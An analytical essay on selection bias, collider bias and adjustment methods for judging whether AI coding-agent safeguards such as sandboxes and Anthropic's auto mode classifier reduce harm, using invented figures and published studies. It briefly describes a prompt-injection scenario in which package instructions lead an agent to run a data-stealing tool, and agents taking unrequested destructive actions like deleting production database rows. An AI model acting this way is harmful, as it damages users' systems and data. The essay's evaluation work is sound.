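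The rental cars in the airbag data show what happens when an analyst overlooks choices made on users' behalf. She should record who made each choice and analyse administrators' choices separately from users' own. If a company of 550 people adopts through a single decision, that provides much less evidence about why people adopt than 550 individual decisions would. Administrators can also disable auto mode, so some apparent non-adopters never had the option and should be excluded when comparing people who chose differently.

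### Measuring the differences before adoption

An analyst can check the direction of selection by comparing the two groups before anyone has adopted the safeguard. Anything she measures afterwards could result from the safeguard itself. For example, adopters may give their agents more access to live systems in the month after turning on a sandbox because they feel protected. Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured engineers' coding and use of Copilot over the 13 weeks before the rollout, and their coworkers' use over the 14 days before each week in question. Non-adopters have no adoption date, so the analyst needs to assign them one, for example by drawing at random from the adopters' dates.

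The usual measure of how far two groups differ is the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between their averages divided by a typical standard deviation:

standardised mean difference = (adopters' mean − non-adopters' mean) / √((adopters' variance + non-adopters' variance) / 2)

Dividing by the standard deviation puts measures with different units on one scale. Unlike a test statistic, the result doesn't grow just because the sample is large. The correlation of −0.004 in the Taiwanese data was statistically significant even though the difference behind it was tiny. As a rule of thumb, many analysts treat a standardised difference above 0.1 in either direction as large enough to need attention.

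The table gives an example. The percentages in the first three rows are new inventions, while the last row comes from the invented population.

| Invented measure, in an ordinary month before adoption | Future adopters | Non-adopters | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the agent access to a live system | 45% | 20% | 0.55 |
| Had already run more than 50 sessions | 60% | 40% | 0.41 |
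| Started at least one session in bypass mode | 30% | 25% | 0.11 |
| Had a serious loss | 4.0% | 1.4% | 0.16 |

The adopters here are more experienced than non-adopters and do more dangerous work, but the two groups differ only slightly in their use of bypass mode. Adopters are also almost three times as likely to have a serious loss (last row), but the standardised difference understates this gap at only 0.16, because the standard deviation of a rare event is large compared with its average. For losses, the analyst should also report the two rates and their ratio.

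The analyst may not have enough losses to compare. Among 1,000 of these invented users, future adopters would have about eight losses in a month and everyone else about 11, and chance could easily change either number by several. The more common measures in the table are less noisy, but they matter only to the extent that they predict losses. The analyst can adjust for differences she has measured, but groups that are similar on these measures may still differ in other ways.

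Monthly averages can also hide adoption after a scare. An analyst can reveal it by plotting adopters' losses for each week before and after they turned the safeguard on. Suppose the invented safeguard does nothing, adopters ordinarily have about 10 losses per 1,000 users a week, and 50 of every 1,000 adopters turned it on because they had a loss the week before. For every 1,000 adopters, the week before adoption then contains about 60 losses, 50 from those users and about 10 from the rest. The four weeks before adoption contain about 90 losses, and the four weeks after contain about 40. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore show losses falling by more than half, even though the safeguard had no effect.

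On the plot, this appears as a sharp spike just before adoption. A steady line above or below the non-adopters' line suggests a lasting difference in risk. A gradual climb over several weeks might mean that adopters were moving to more dangerous projects and turned on the safeguard as they did so. Their losses could have kept climbing without the safeguard, so a before-and-after comparison would make it look worse than it is. Where serious losses are too rare to plot, the analyst can plot interruptions and rewinds, which are more frequent but also have harmless causes.

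A related check is to repeat the analysis with a false, earlier adoption date. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated how many more pull requests engineers merged after adopting a command-line agent, then moved the start date back three months. The estimate at the false date was −1.1% (interval −10.6% to +8.6%), so they found no sign that adopters' output was already rising relative to other engineers', although the interval is too wide to rule out a modest change. With safeguards, a fall in losses at a false date would mean that something other than the safeguard was reducing them.

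None of these checks can include people who turned the safeguard on during their first session, because they have no earlier record. They might be the most cautious users, or experienced ones setting up a new computer. The analyst can count them and compare what the product recorded at sign-up, such as operating system and account type, but she can't find out how often they would have had losses without the safeguard.

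## What a comparison of adopters and non-adopters measures

The naive comparison subtracts non-adopters' average losses from adopters' average losses. The result equals the safeguard's average effect on adopters only if adopters would have had the same average losses as non-adopters without it. Otherwise, the error is the average losses adopters would have had without the safeguard, minus non-adopters' average losses.

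### The selection-bias identity

Let D be 1 for adopters and 0 for non-adopters, and let E[Y | D = 1] mean the average outcome among adopters. Adopters have the safeguard, so their recorded losses are Y(1). Non-adopters' recorded losses are Y(0). The naive comparison is therefore:

E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]

The records never contain E[Y(0) | D = 1], the losses that adopters would have had without the safeguard. Subtracting this quantity and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but splits it in two:

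naive comparison = (E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1]) + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0])

naive comparison = effect on adopters + selection bias

Selection bias is the gap there would be between adopters and non-adopters if nobody had the safeguard. In the invented population, adopters have 24 losses per 1,000 users a month and non-adopters have 13.75. Without the safeguard, adopters would have 40:

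24 − 13.75 = (24 − 40) + (40 − 13.75)

+10.25 = −16 + 26.25

A safeguard that prevents 16 losses per 1,000 adopters therefore appears to cause 10.25. With real data, an analyst would see only the two loss rates, 24 and 13.75 per 1,000, and these would be the same if adopters were no riskier than other users and the safeguard did cause the extra losses.

Collecting more data does not remove selection bias. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter that derives the same identity, uses a 2005 survey in which Americans rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and the 90,049 who had not averaged 2.07. The gap is nearly 59 times its standard error, so it is not due to chance. The obvious explanation is that sick people go to hospital, and surveying ten times as many people would only have measured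 the same misleading gap more precisely.

The split also works for ratios, but the two parts multiply. The adopters in the invented example have about 1.75 times the losses of non-adopters because they started with 2.9 times the risk and the safeguard multiplied their losses by 0.6.

Removing the selection bias leaves the effect on adopters, which can be far from the average effect. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* derives the extra term that separates them:

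naive comparison = average effect + selection bias + non-adopters' share × (effect on adopters − effect on non-adopters)

+10.25 = −8.7 + 26.25 + 0.8 × (−16 + 6.875)

The chapter illustrates this with an imaginary doctor who knows how long each of ten COVID-19 patients would live with and without a ventilator, and ventilates only the five who would live longer with one. On average, those five live 4.4 years longer than they would have without ventilators, but 0.4 years less than the other five, who were much healthier to begin with. An analyst who compared the two groups would conclude that ventilators shorten lives, even though ventilating all ten patients rather than none would add an average of 0.6 years.

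### How selection can flatter a safeguard or hide its effect

Selection bias can also be negative. Suppose cautious people turn on a feature that does nothing. They have five losses per 1,000 users a month, with or without it, and non-adopters have 15. Adopters have 67% fewer losses, and the company might well advertise that the feature prevents 67% of losses.

| Invented case | Adopters' losses | Adopters' losses without the safeguard | Non-adopters' losses | Naive comparison | Effect on adopters | Selection bias |
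|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier adopters, useful safeguard | 24 | 40 | 13.75 | +10.25 | −16 | +26.25 |
| Cautious adopters, useless feature | 5 | 5 | 15 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Extra risk and protection cancel out | 15 | 30 | 15 | 0 | −15 | +15 |

The last row resembles another example in *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, in which a sailor turns her rudder to offset each gust of wind and the boat travels in a straight line. Someone watching from above would see the rudder move without the boat changing direction, and might decide that the rudder was broken. Similarly, if users turn safeguards on when their work becomes dangerous, a useful safeguard could show no relationship with losses.

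A naive comparison can still bound a safeguard's effect if the analyst knows the direction of the selection bias. If adopters were riskier to begin with and still have fewer losses than non-adopters, the safeguard prevents at least as many losses as the gap between the two groups. If adopters were safer to begin with, it prevents at most that many. When the direction is uncertain, as it is for most agent safeguards, the comparison gives neither a minimum nor a maximum.

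Selection can also be mistaken for risk compensation. Suppose laboratory tests show that a sandbox prevents 60% of losses when behaviour stays the same. If the adopters in the invented example behave as before, their losses fall from 40 to 16. An analyst who assumes that they started with the same losses as non-adopters, 13.75, will expect the sandbox to reduce them to 5.5. She finds 16 and may blame the extra 10.5 on adopters becoming careless, when all of it comes from selection.

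An analyst can just as easily miss a real change in behaviour. Suppose the sandbox would cut cautious adopters' losses from five to two if they behaved as before, but they take so many more risks that their losses return to five. Non-adopters have 15. The analyst sees 67% fewer losses among adopters, slightly better than the laboratory result, and concludes that adopters haven't changed their behaviour, when their extra risk-taking has cancelled out the sandbox's entire benefit.

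### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of users in different modes, in the post announcing that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. The company examined sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales. One measured the severity of any harm, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a production database and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

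Under manual approval, 6.3% of flagged sessions contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 for severity and that the user had not explicitly asked for. In auto mode, 2.4% did. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, which the company takes to suggest that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. It does not report how many sessions it graded, what causes the pipeline to flag a session, or any adjustment for differences between the two groups.

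Whether a session appeared in this comparison, and on which side, depended on which mode the user chose, whether the account holder had consented to data use, and whether the pipeline flagged the session. These filters can distort the result in different ways.

**Choice of mode.** Some users leave auto mode when the work becomes dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who checks every tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches back to manual review when the agent comments on colleagues' code. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production by hand. If many users follow this advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause production-level harm, and auto mode will look safer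 than it is.

Claude Code also switches sessions from auto mode to manual approval on its own, after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. The sessions it switches are probably among the riskiest, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it classified sessions that used both modes.

Some users could not choose auto mode. Anthropic's *Week 16 · April 13–17, 2026* (2026) reports that it opened to subscribers on the Max plan in mid-April, and only with the Opus 4.7 model. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) announced its extension to the cheaper Pro plan and to another model, Sonnet 4.6. All Pro sessions in the first weeks of the study period were therefore outside auto mode. If the models that supported auto mode made fewer serious mistakes than the others, part of the gap could reflect the model rather than the mode.

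Other differences would make auto mode look worse. Vorwerck describes an agent at Nuro that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. An all-night session contains many more actions than a short one, so it has more chances to go wrong. Comparing incidents per session could therefore make auto mode look more dangerous even if each action was safer. The overall direction of the selection bias is unclear.

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, people on the Free, Pro and Max plans can choose whether Anthropic trains models on their data. The company doesn't train on data from Team, Enterprise and API customers unless they opt in. The comparison therefore probably describes mainly individual subscribers, even though the new default also applied to the Team plan and many of the most valuable production systems presumably belong to businesses.

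People who agree to share data can differ greatly from those who don't. *Collider scope* gives the example of UK Biobank, a health study that invited about nine million people and recruited about 5% of them. Among its participants, 11% smoked, compared with 19% of the general population. For Claude Code, suppose that freelancers with confidential client work tend to refuse to share data and also tend to check each command carefully. The data would then leave out some of the most careful manual reviewers, making manual approval look worse than it is.

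**Flagging.** The percentages describe flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged as well as on how much harm occurred. In each mode:

share of flagged sessions with harm = share of all sessions with harm × share of harmful sessions flagged ÷ share of all sessions flagged

The table gives three sets of invented counts that match Anthropic's percentages. Each assumes 10,000 sessions per mode and a pipeline that flags every harmful session.

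| Invented case | Manual: harmful sessions among those flagged | Auto mode: harmful sessions among those flagged | Harmful per 1,000 of all sessions, manual and auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar numbers flagged | 20 of 320 (6.3%) | 8 of 333 (2.4%) | 2.0 and 0.8 |
| More harmless auto mode sessions flagged | 20 of 320 (6.3%) | 20 of 833 (2.4%) | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| Many more harmless auto mode sessions flagged | 20 of 320 (6.3%) | 40 of 1,667 (2.4%) | 2.0 and 4.0 |

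In the middle row, harm is equally common in both modes, and the gap appears only because the pipeline flags 2.6 times as many auto mode sessions. In the last row, harm is twice as common in auto mode. The error could also be in the opposite direction if the pipeline flags more harmless sessions under manual approval.

Flagging might differ between modes. Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May included an action that auto mode had blocked. If the pipeline treats a blocked action as a warning sign, it will flag many auto mode sessions in which nothing bad happened. In some of these, the classifier would have stopped a dangerous action, but in others it would have blocked a harmless command, which would lower auto mode's percentage without preventing any harm.

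Epidemiologists call this distortion collider bias. It occurs when two things affect whether a case enters the data, which can make them appear related even if they aren't. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when tests went mainly to people who were severely ill and to healthcare workers, who were tested often because of their jobs. Among people with test results, healthcare workers were much less likely to have severe disease, so working in healthcare looked protective. Harmless auto mode sessions could distort the comparison in the same way as the healthcare workers' mild cases.

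Many traits may affect who enters the data. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* found that 811 of 2,556 characteristics of UK Biobank participants were associated with having had a COVID-19 test.

Filtering can hide a real difference as well as create a false one. Police records omit people whom officers noticed but didn't investigate. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* argues that this omission can bias estimates of discrimination even among those they did investigate. *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* estimates that Black civilians made up 56% of people arrested in Chicago and Seattle but about 49% of those at risk of arrest. Correcting for this doubled the measured racial disparity in the use of force.

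Randomly assigning the mode would solve the problem of self-selection, but not the problem of flagging, because the mode can affect which sessions the pipeline flags. Consent would be less of a problem. If users decided whether to consent before the company assigned the modes, the comparison would be fair for those who consented, though it might not apply to others.

Anthropic could address much of the uncertainty about flagging by publishing how many sessions ran in each mode and how many of those were flagged. It could also grade a random sample of unflagged sessions to check whether the pipeline misses more harm in one mode than in another. The sample would have to be large, because serious harm is rare.

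Anthropic does not specify whether the grader treats a user's approval of a command as an explicit request. Under manual approval, a user may not have asked for a database to be cleared but may have knowingly approved the command when the agent proposed it. If the grader doesn't treat approval as a request, some of the harm counted as unintended under manual approval resulted from the user's own informed decision.

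The comparison is some evidence that auto mode reduces harm, since a real benefit would produce a gap like this one. But it doesn't establish that auto mode cut harm by the 62% that the two percentages imply, or that it cut harm at all. It takes a separate calculation to work out how strong the hidden differences between adopters and non-adopters would have to be to explain the gap.

### A test in which nobody chose the mode

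In the same post, Anthropic reports a test that avoids the problem of self-selection. It slipped one dangerous command into the session of each of its 1,053 paid testers, and had auto mode judge the same commands. The testers refused 13.6% of them and auto mode blocked 89%. The table shows how the decisions overlapped. Anthropic gives the total refusals, the total blocks and the two counts of disagreements, and the other numbers follow by subtraction.

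| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Cautious testers might have been more likely to refuse commands, but their caution couldn't change which commands auto mode evaluated. Selection into a mode therefore cannot explain the gap. Chance cannot explain it either, because 800 disagreements went in one direction and six in the other. A quick human check would probably add little to auto mode, since testers refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed.

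The test measures detection, but total harm also depends on how often agents propose dangerous commands, what they do after being blocked and how much damage each command would cause. Users who trust auto mode may give the agent riskier work, and the test could not measure this because the testers didn't choose their own tasks.

The testers may also have behaved differently from ordinary users. They were working in an environment set up for the study, and might well have read a command more carefully if it could have deleted their own work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

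The commands were also unusually easy to recognise as dangerous, whereas real mistakes often look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal. Auto mode missed 11% of these commands, but an early version missed 17% in Anthropic's much smaller sample of real overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from that earlier test, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

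Some dangerous commands look harmless. On his weblog, Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly steals data. He isn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this.

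A classifier can also achieve a high detection rate by blocking too much, since one that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate for the tester study. The 0.4% false alarm rate in its earlier test on harmless actions is reassuring, but it comes from a different version of the classifier and from Anthropic's own employees.

In the post, auto mode let through 87% fewer dangerous commands than the testers did, while the flagged sessions show a 62% lower rate of serious harm. The difference between these figures is hard to attribute to risk compensation because they come from different people, different commands and different versions of "manual approval". The 62% may also reflect selection and flagging. The two figures could therefore differ even if users' behaviour had not changed.

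### Claims about output and interruptions

The same problems affect claims about productivity. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise adopters of auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests) and attributes this to fewer interruptions. It doesn't specify the comparison group, the period or any adjustment for differences between users.

Selection could easily explain much of the gap between auto mode users and colleagues who don't use it. Busy engineers were more likely to try the command-line agent that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied, and the same may be true of auto mode. Suppose that auto mode users create ten pull requests a month and other users create eight, a gap of 25%. The effect of auto mode is zero if its users were already creating ten before they turned it on, and about 11% if they were creating nine.

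If Anthropic compared the same users before and after they adopted auto mode, lasting differences between people would not bias the result, but other changes over time still could. For example, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and a better model could have raised output in any mode. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output, because an engineer can split the same work into more of them. The figure is evidence that heavy use of auto mode and high output tend to go together in these organisations, but it does not show how much a company's output would rise if it switched everyone to auto mode.

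Cursor's claim that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often is more convincing, because the sandbox is designed to reduce interruptions. Haugland explains that a sandboxed agent runs commands freely and asks for approval only when it needs to go outside the sandbox, most often to reach the internet. Some reduction is therefore very likely, and the main uncertainty is its size.

About a third of requests on supported platforms were running in the sandbox when Haugland wrote, and those requests may have differed from the rest. Suppose that agents stop 10 times per 100 routine requests and 30 times per 100 requests that need the internet, whether or not they run in a sandbox. If 10% of sandboxed requests need the internet, sandboxed agents will stop 12 times per 100 requests. If half of unsandboxed requests need it, unsandboxed agents will stop 20 times per 100. Sandboxed agents then stop 40% less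 often, even though the sandbox has no effect on either kind of request.

This example is deliberately extreme, and selection could also work the other way. Users who run agents without a sandbox and automatically approve every command rarely see them stop. If Cursor counted these users' requests as unsandboxed, the sandbox would reduce interruptions by more than 40% for people who had been approving commands by hand.

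Cursor introduced the sandbox gradually, which could have allowed a much better comparison if it had picked the first recipients at random. Haugland doesn't report whether it did, how Cursor defined a stop, or whether it adjusted for the kind of request. The 40% figure plausibly describes how sandboxed and unsandboxed agents differed in use, but a user who turns the sandbox on could see a larger or smaller change.

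Fewer stops also don't guarantee that more work gets done. Cursor compared agents with and without the sandbox on its internal benchmark, where users' choices don't affect the results, and found that sandboxed agents often retried the same blocked command without asking for the permission they needed. An agent stuck this way makes no progress, even though it doesn't interrupt its user. Haugland reports that benchmark performance improved significantly after Cursor changed the error messages to explain which restriction had blocked the command.

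## Adjusting the records for measured differences

If adopters and non-adopters differed only in ways that telemetry records, an analyst could remove the selection bias by comparing each adopter with non-adopters who had looked the same before anyone turned the safeguard on. This method, called adjustment, corrects only for measured differences, and adjusting for the wrong ones can make the estimate worse.

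### Finding comparable non-adopters

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure to estimate how the code editor Cursor changes open-source projects. It compared 806 projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 that had not. The steps are the same for a safeguard, although Cursor's agent is not one.

The analyst first fixes each adopter's start date. He et al. used the day a Cursor configuration file first appeared in the project, while telemetry would show when a user turned on a safeguard. The analyst gives each non-adopter the start date of a similar adopter and counts losses from that date in both groups. She also has to decide who is an adopter without using anything that happened after the start date. Counting only people who kept a sandbox on for 30 days, for example, would make the sandbox look safer than it is. Someone who lost a project in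 the first week and then left the product would be excluded from the adopters, while a non-adopter who did the same would stay in the comparison.

Next, the analyst measures the characteristics that might affect both adoption and losses, using only records from before the start date. A study by He and colleagues included six months of history, month by month, because two projects with equal activity may differ if one is growing and the other is shrinking. Similarly, two users whose agents have equal access to company servers may differ if one agent's access has been steadily increasing.

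She then checks that comparable non-adopters exist. If administrators impose a sandbox on everyone who can deploy to production, there are no unprotected deployers for comparison, so she has to leave deployers out and limit her conclusion to the other users. A common check uses the propensity score, which is the estimated probability that someone with given characteristics adopts. In He and colleagues' data, a randomly chosen adopter had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-adopter 83–91% of the time. They take this as a sign that their model predicted adoption well, but it also means that most non-adopters looked quite unlike the adopters. They could still find matches because they had up to 10,000 candidates for each month, but an analyst with a few hundred users might not.

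The last step is to adjust for the measured differences. In this example, 1,000 people from the hypothetical population differ in whether their agent had access to a live system before adoption. The split of the non-adopters' losses is made up for this example.

| Invented group | Adopters | Non-adopters | Non-adopters' losses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live access | 90 | 160 | 43.75 |
| No live access | 110 | 640 | 6.25 |
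| Everyone | 200 | 800 | 13.75 |

With matching, the analyst pairs each adopter with one or more non-adopters who have the same kind of access. He et al. used three matches per project because, with only one, many adopters shared the same match. With weighting, the analyst keeps all the non-adopters but counts each one with live access as 90/160 of a person and each of the others as 110/640. Either way, 45% of the comparison group has live access, the same share as among adopters, and its losses are 0.45 × 43.75 + 0.55 × 6.25 = 23.1 per 1,000.

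With regression, the analyst fits an equation that uses adoption and all the measured characteristics to predict losses. Regression can handle many characteristics, but where there are no comparable non-adopters, it extrapolates and may give a precise-looking answer that no data support.

These adjustments estimate the effect on adopters, because they make the non-adopters resemble the adopters. To estimate the average effect across the whole population, the analyst would make both groups resemble that population, which also requires adopters similar to every kind of non-adopter.

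### What the records leave out

Adopters in the example have 24 losses per 1,000, so the adjusted comparison gives a difference of +0.9, down from +10.25 in the naive comparison. The true effect on adopters is −16, so selection bias added 26.25 losses per 1,000 to the naive estimate, and adjustment removed 9.4 of them. An analyst who sees +0.9 will probably conclude that the safeguard does nothing.

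Her estimate would be right if adopters and non-adopters with the same measured characteristics, X, would have had the same average losses without the safeguard:

E[Y(0) | D = 1, X] = E[Y(0) | D = 0, X]

This assumption is usually called "no unmeasured confounding", where a confounder is something that affects both adoption and losses. One way to judge it is to take two users with identical records and ask why only one turned the safeguard on. The comparison is probably fair if the adopter happened to read the release notes, but not if he worries more about accidents or is about to start a database migration.

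Risk appetite is especially hard to adjust for because it can affect both adoption and losses but barely shows up in telemetry. Adding more measures may help, but the analyst can't tell from the records whether they are enough. He et al. concede that developers' expertise and team culture may still differ between their groups, and consider perfect matching "generally impossible in our setting".

### Why current task type should stay out of the adjustment

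People with dangerous work may be more likely to turn a safeguard on, which is a reason to adjust for the danger of a user's current tasks. But feeling protected may also lead people to delegate more dangerous work, and an analyst who compares only tasks of the same type leaves this risk compensation out of the estimated effect.

| Invented case | Share of tasks that are risky | Risky tasks that end in loss | Safe tasks that end in loss | All tasks that end in loss |
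|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |
| With the safeguard | 30% | 5% | 0.5% | 1.85% |

Losses halve within each type of task, so adjusting for task type gives an estimate that the safeguard halves losses. But the safeguard barely changes total losses, because users give the agent three times as many risky tasks with it on.

The halving is still useful to an engineer who wants to know how well the safeguard works on a given kind of task. But an analyst can't estimate it just by comparing records of risky tasks done with and without protection, because different kinds of people do them. People who do risky tasks without protection may be unusually bold or unusually skilled, while those who do them with protection include cautious people who would otherwise have avoided them.

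The study by He and colleagues has a similar complication. They estimate that Cursor increased static analysis warnings (automated alerts about possible bugs and other flaws) by 30%. Their model adjusts for the number of lines of code each month, including after adoption. But they also find that Cursor led projects to add more code, and larger projects tend to have more warnings. The 30% estimate therefore leaves out at least some of the warnings that came from this growth, so the total increase was probably larger.

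The usual solution is to adjust for users' task mix before adoption but not after it. This works if the safeguard caused the later change in task mix. But suppose the users in the table turned the safeguard on because a risky project was about to start. Without it, 30% of their tasks would still have been risky, and 3.7% of all their tasks would have ended in loss. The safeguard would then have halved their losses, but adjusting only for the earlier task mix would miss this effect.

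Telemetry would show the same shift from 10% to 30% in both cases. If the safeguard caused part of the shift and the rest was already planned, the true effect is a reduction of between 0.05 and 1.85 percentage points. Records of planned work, such as tickets that users opened before adopting the safeguard, could narrow this range.

### Comparing users with themselves

Comparing the same person with the safeguard on and off removes the influence of every trait that stays fixed, such as a lifelong habit of taking risks, even if nobody has measured it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used this approach to study output at Microsoft. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used a command-line agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50.1% more when they used it on five or more days.

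These comparisons don't account for anything that changes from week to week. Someone on holiday uses no agent and merges few pull requests, which would make the agent appear to increase productivity. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may have had easier tasks in weeks of heavy use, and interpret the result as an association rather than an effect.

The obvious problem with safeguards is that people may turn them on for dangerous jobs. In the earlier example, the 1,000 invented users with access to a safeguard turned it on only for dangerous sessions. They had 16 losses in 5,000 protected sessions and eight in 15,000 unprotected ones. Comparing these users' protected sessions with their own unprotected ones suggests that the safeguard multiplies the risk by six, when it actually halves the risk of a dangerous session. Pooling everyone's sessions was also misleading, but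 it made the safeguard appear only to double the risk.

An analyst can avoid sorting sessions this way by comparing whole months before and after a user first adopted the safeguard. Other things may have changed between those months, such as the model behind the agent, so she subtracts the change in non-adopters' losses over the same period. This method is called difference-in-differences, and He and colleagues used it for their matched projects. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that adopters' losses would have changed by the same amount as non-adopters' losses if nobody had adopted the safeguard.

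"In the same way" can mean by the same amount or by the same percentage, and the choice makes a large difference when one group starts with about three times the risk. Suppose a better model cuts everyone's losses by 20%, and the safeguard cuts adopters' remaining losses by 40%. Non-adopters' losses fall from 13.75 to 11 per 1,000, and adopters' losses fall from 40 to 19.2. Subtracting one group's change from the other's gives an estimate of about 18 losses prevented per 1,000 adopters, but the safeguard prevented only 12.8. Using ratios gives the correct answer. Adopters' losses fell to 48% of their starting level and non-adopters' to 80%, and 48% divided by 80% is 60%, a 40% reduction.

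He and colleagues checked whether the two groups' trends had diverged before adoption and found no significant sign that they had. An analyst of safeguards should do the same, but a sudden change could still mislead her. People who adopt after an accident, or on the day a dangerous project begins, may have had the same trend as everyone else until that week.

### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome or a period that the safeguard cannot affect. If adopters still differ from non-adopters there after adjustment, the adjustment has missed something.

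Epidemiologists used this method to investigate claims that influenza vaccination greatly reduced deaths among older people. A vaccine can't prevent deaths from influenza before the virus is circulating, so vaccinated and unvaccinated people should die at similar rates then if they are otherwise alike. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period:

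| Period | Risk of death among vaccinated people, relative to unvaccinated (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Before influenza season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) |
| During influenza season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) |
| After influenza season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) |

Vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die before the season began, and the researchers conclude that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated. They also found that this bias was large enough to explain the whole difference in deaths during the season. If the bias had faded at a steady rate, the ratio of vaccinated to unvaccinated people's risk of death would have been around 0.55 in the middle period even if the vaccine had no effect. These comparisons couldn't measure the vaccine's effect on deaths, so they don't show that it was useless.

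Adjusting for medical diagnoses made the apparent benefit larger in all three periods. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* found the same in data on about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, using both regression and propensity scores. Two biases were probably partly cancelling out. People with chronic illnesses have more reason to get vaccinated, which makes the vaccine look worse, while very frail people are less likely to get vaccinated, which makes it look better. Adjusting for diagnoses removes much of the first bias and leaves the second. The same could happen with agent users if adopters do more dangerous work but are also more careful. An analyst who adjusts only for the work would then exaggerate the safeguard's benefit.

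Better measurement can solve the problem. MDedge, a medical news service, describes a 2008 study in which vaccinated people appeared to have a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before influenza season. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for frailty and illness. But such success seems far from routine. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, found that nearly half of the studies it examined still showed significant "effects" outside influenza season after adjustment.

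The review also cites a plausibility check. Observational studies reported that influenza vaccination cut older people's deaths by about half, but influenza was estimated to cause less than 10% of deaths in this age group, so even a perfect vaccine couldn't have had that effect. Similarly, if a sandbox limits only shell commands, which cause 30% of losses, it can't directly prevent more than 30% of losses. If adopters have 60% fewer losses, something else must explain at least half of the gap.

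When a safeguard covers only some of an agent's tools, losses through the other tools can serve as a negative control. Zed's sandbox, for example, covers the terminal but not the file-editing tool. Suppose adopters of a sandbox like this have half as many losses through the terminal as non-adopters, but also 25% fewer through file edits. If selection affects both kinds of loss in the same proportion, the ratio due to the sandbox alone is 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 0.67, so the sandbox cuts terminal losses by a third rather than a half.

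Risk compensation can bias this control. People who feel protected by the sandbox may also check file edits less carefully, so a difference in file-edit losses could come from changed behaviour. A period before adoption, like the pre-season periods in the vaccine studies, avoids this problem because people have not yet had a chance to respond to the safeguard. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used this kind of control when they tried a false adoption date.

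### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how large an unmeasured difference would need to be to change the conclusion. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced a popular measure called the E-value. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) defines it as the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the result away completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1:

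E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

To calculate the E-value for a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first divides 1 by the ratio. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives an E-value of 1.92 for a risk ratio of 1.3 and 3.41 for a risk ratio of 2.

Among Anthropic's flagged sessions, serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The ratio is 2.625, so the E-value is about 4.7. A hidden factor such as production work could explain the entire gap if it were 4.7 times as common in manual sessions as in auto mode sessions and made serious harm 4.7 times as likely. If one of these ratios were lower, the other would have to be higher, for example 3.2 and 10.

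An E-value of 4.7 probably shouldn't be reassuring here, because a severity score of 7 means production-level harm, which a session that never touches production can rarely cause. Production work may therefore be so strongly associated with the outcome that it would explain the whole difference if it were only about 2.6 times as common under manual approval. Suppose that 26% of flagged manual sessions and 10% of flagged auto mode sessions touch production, and that 24% of these end in serious harm whatever the mode. The two percentages would then be about 6.3% and 2.4%, even if auto mode had no effect. Such a difference in production work is plausible, since Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand. This explanation works less well for the gaps the company also found at lower severity levels, but it hasn't published their sizes.

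The E-value also doesn't account for chance, so analysts usually calculate a second one from the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. Anthropic hasn't published the counts this requires. If 20 of 320 sessions were harmful under manual approval and 8 of 333 were harmful in auto mode (invented counts that fit its percentages), the interval would start at about 1.16 and the second E-value would be only 1.6.

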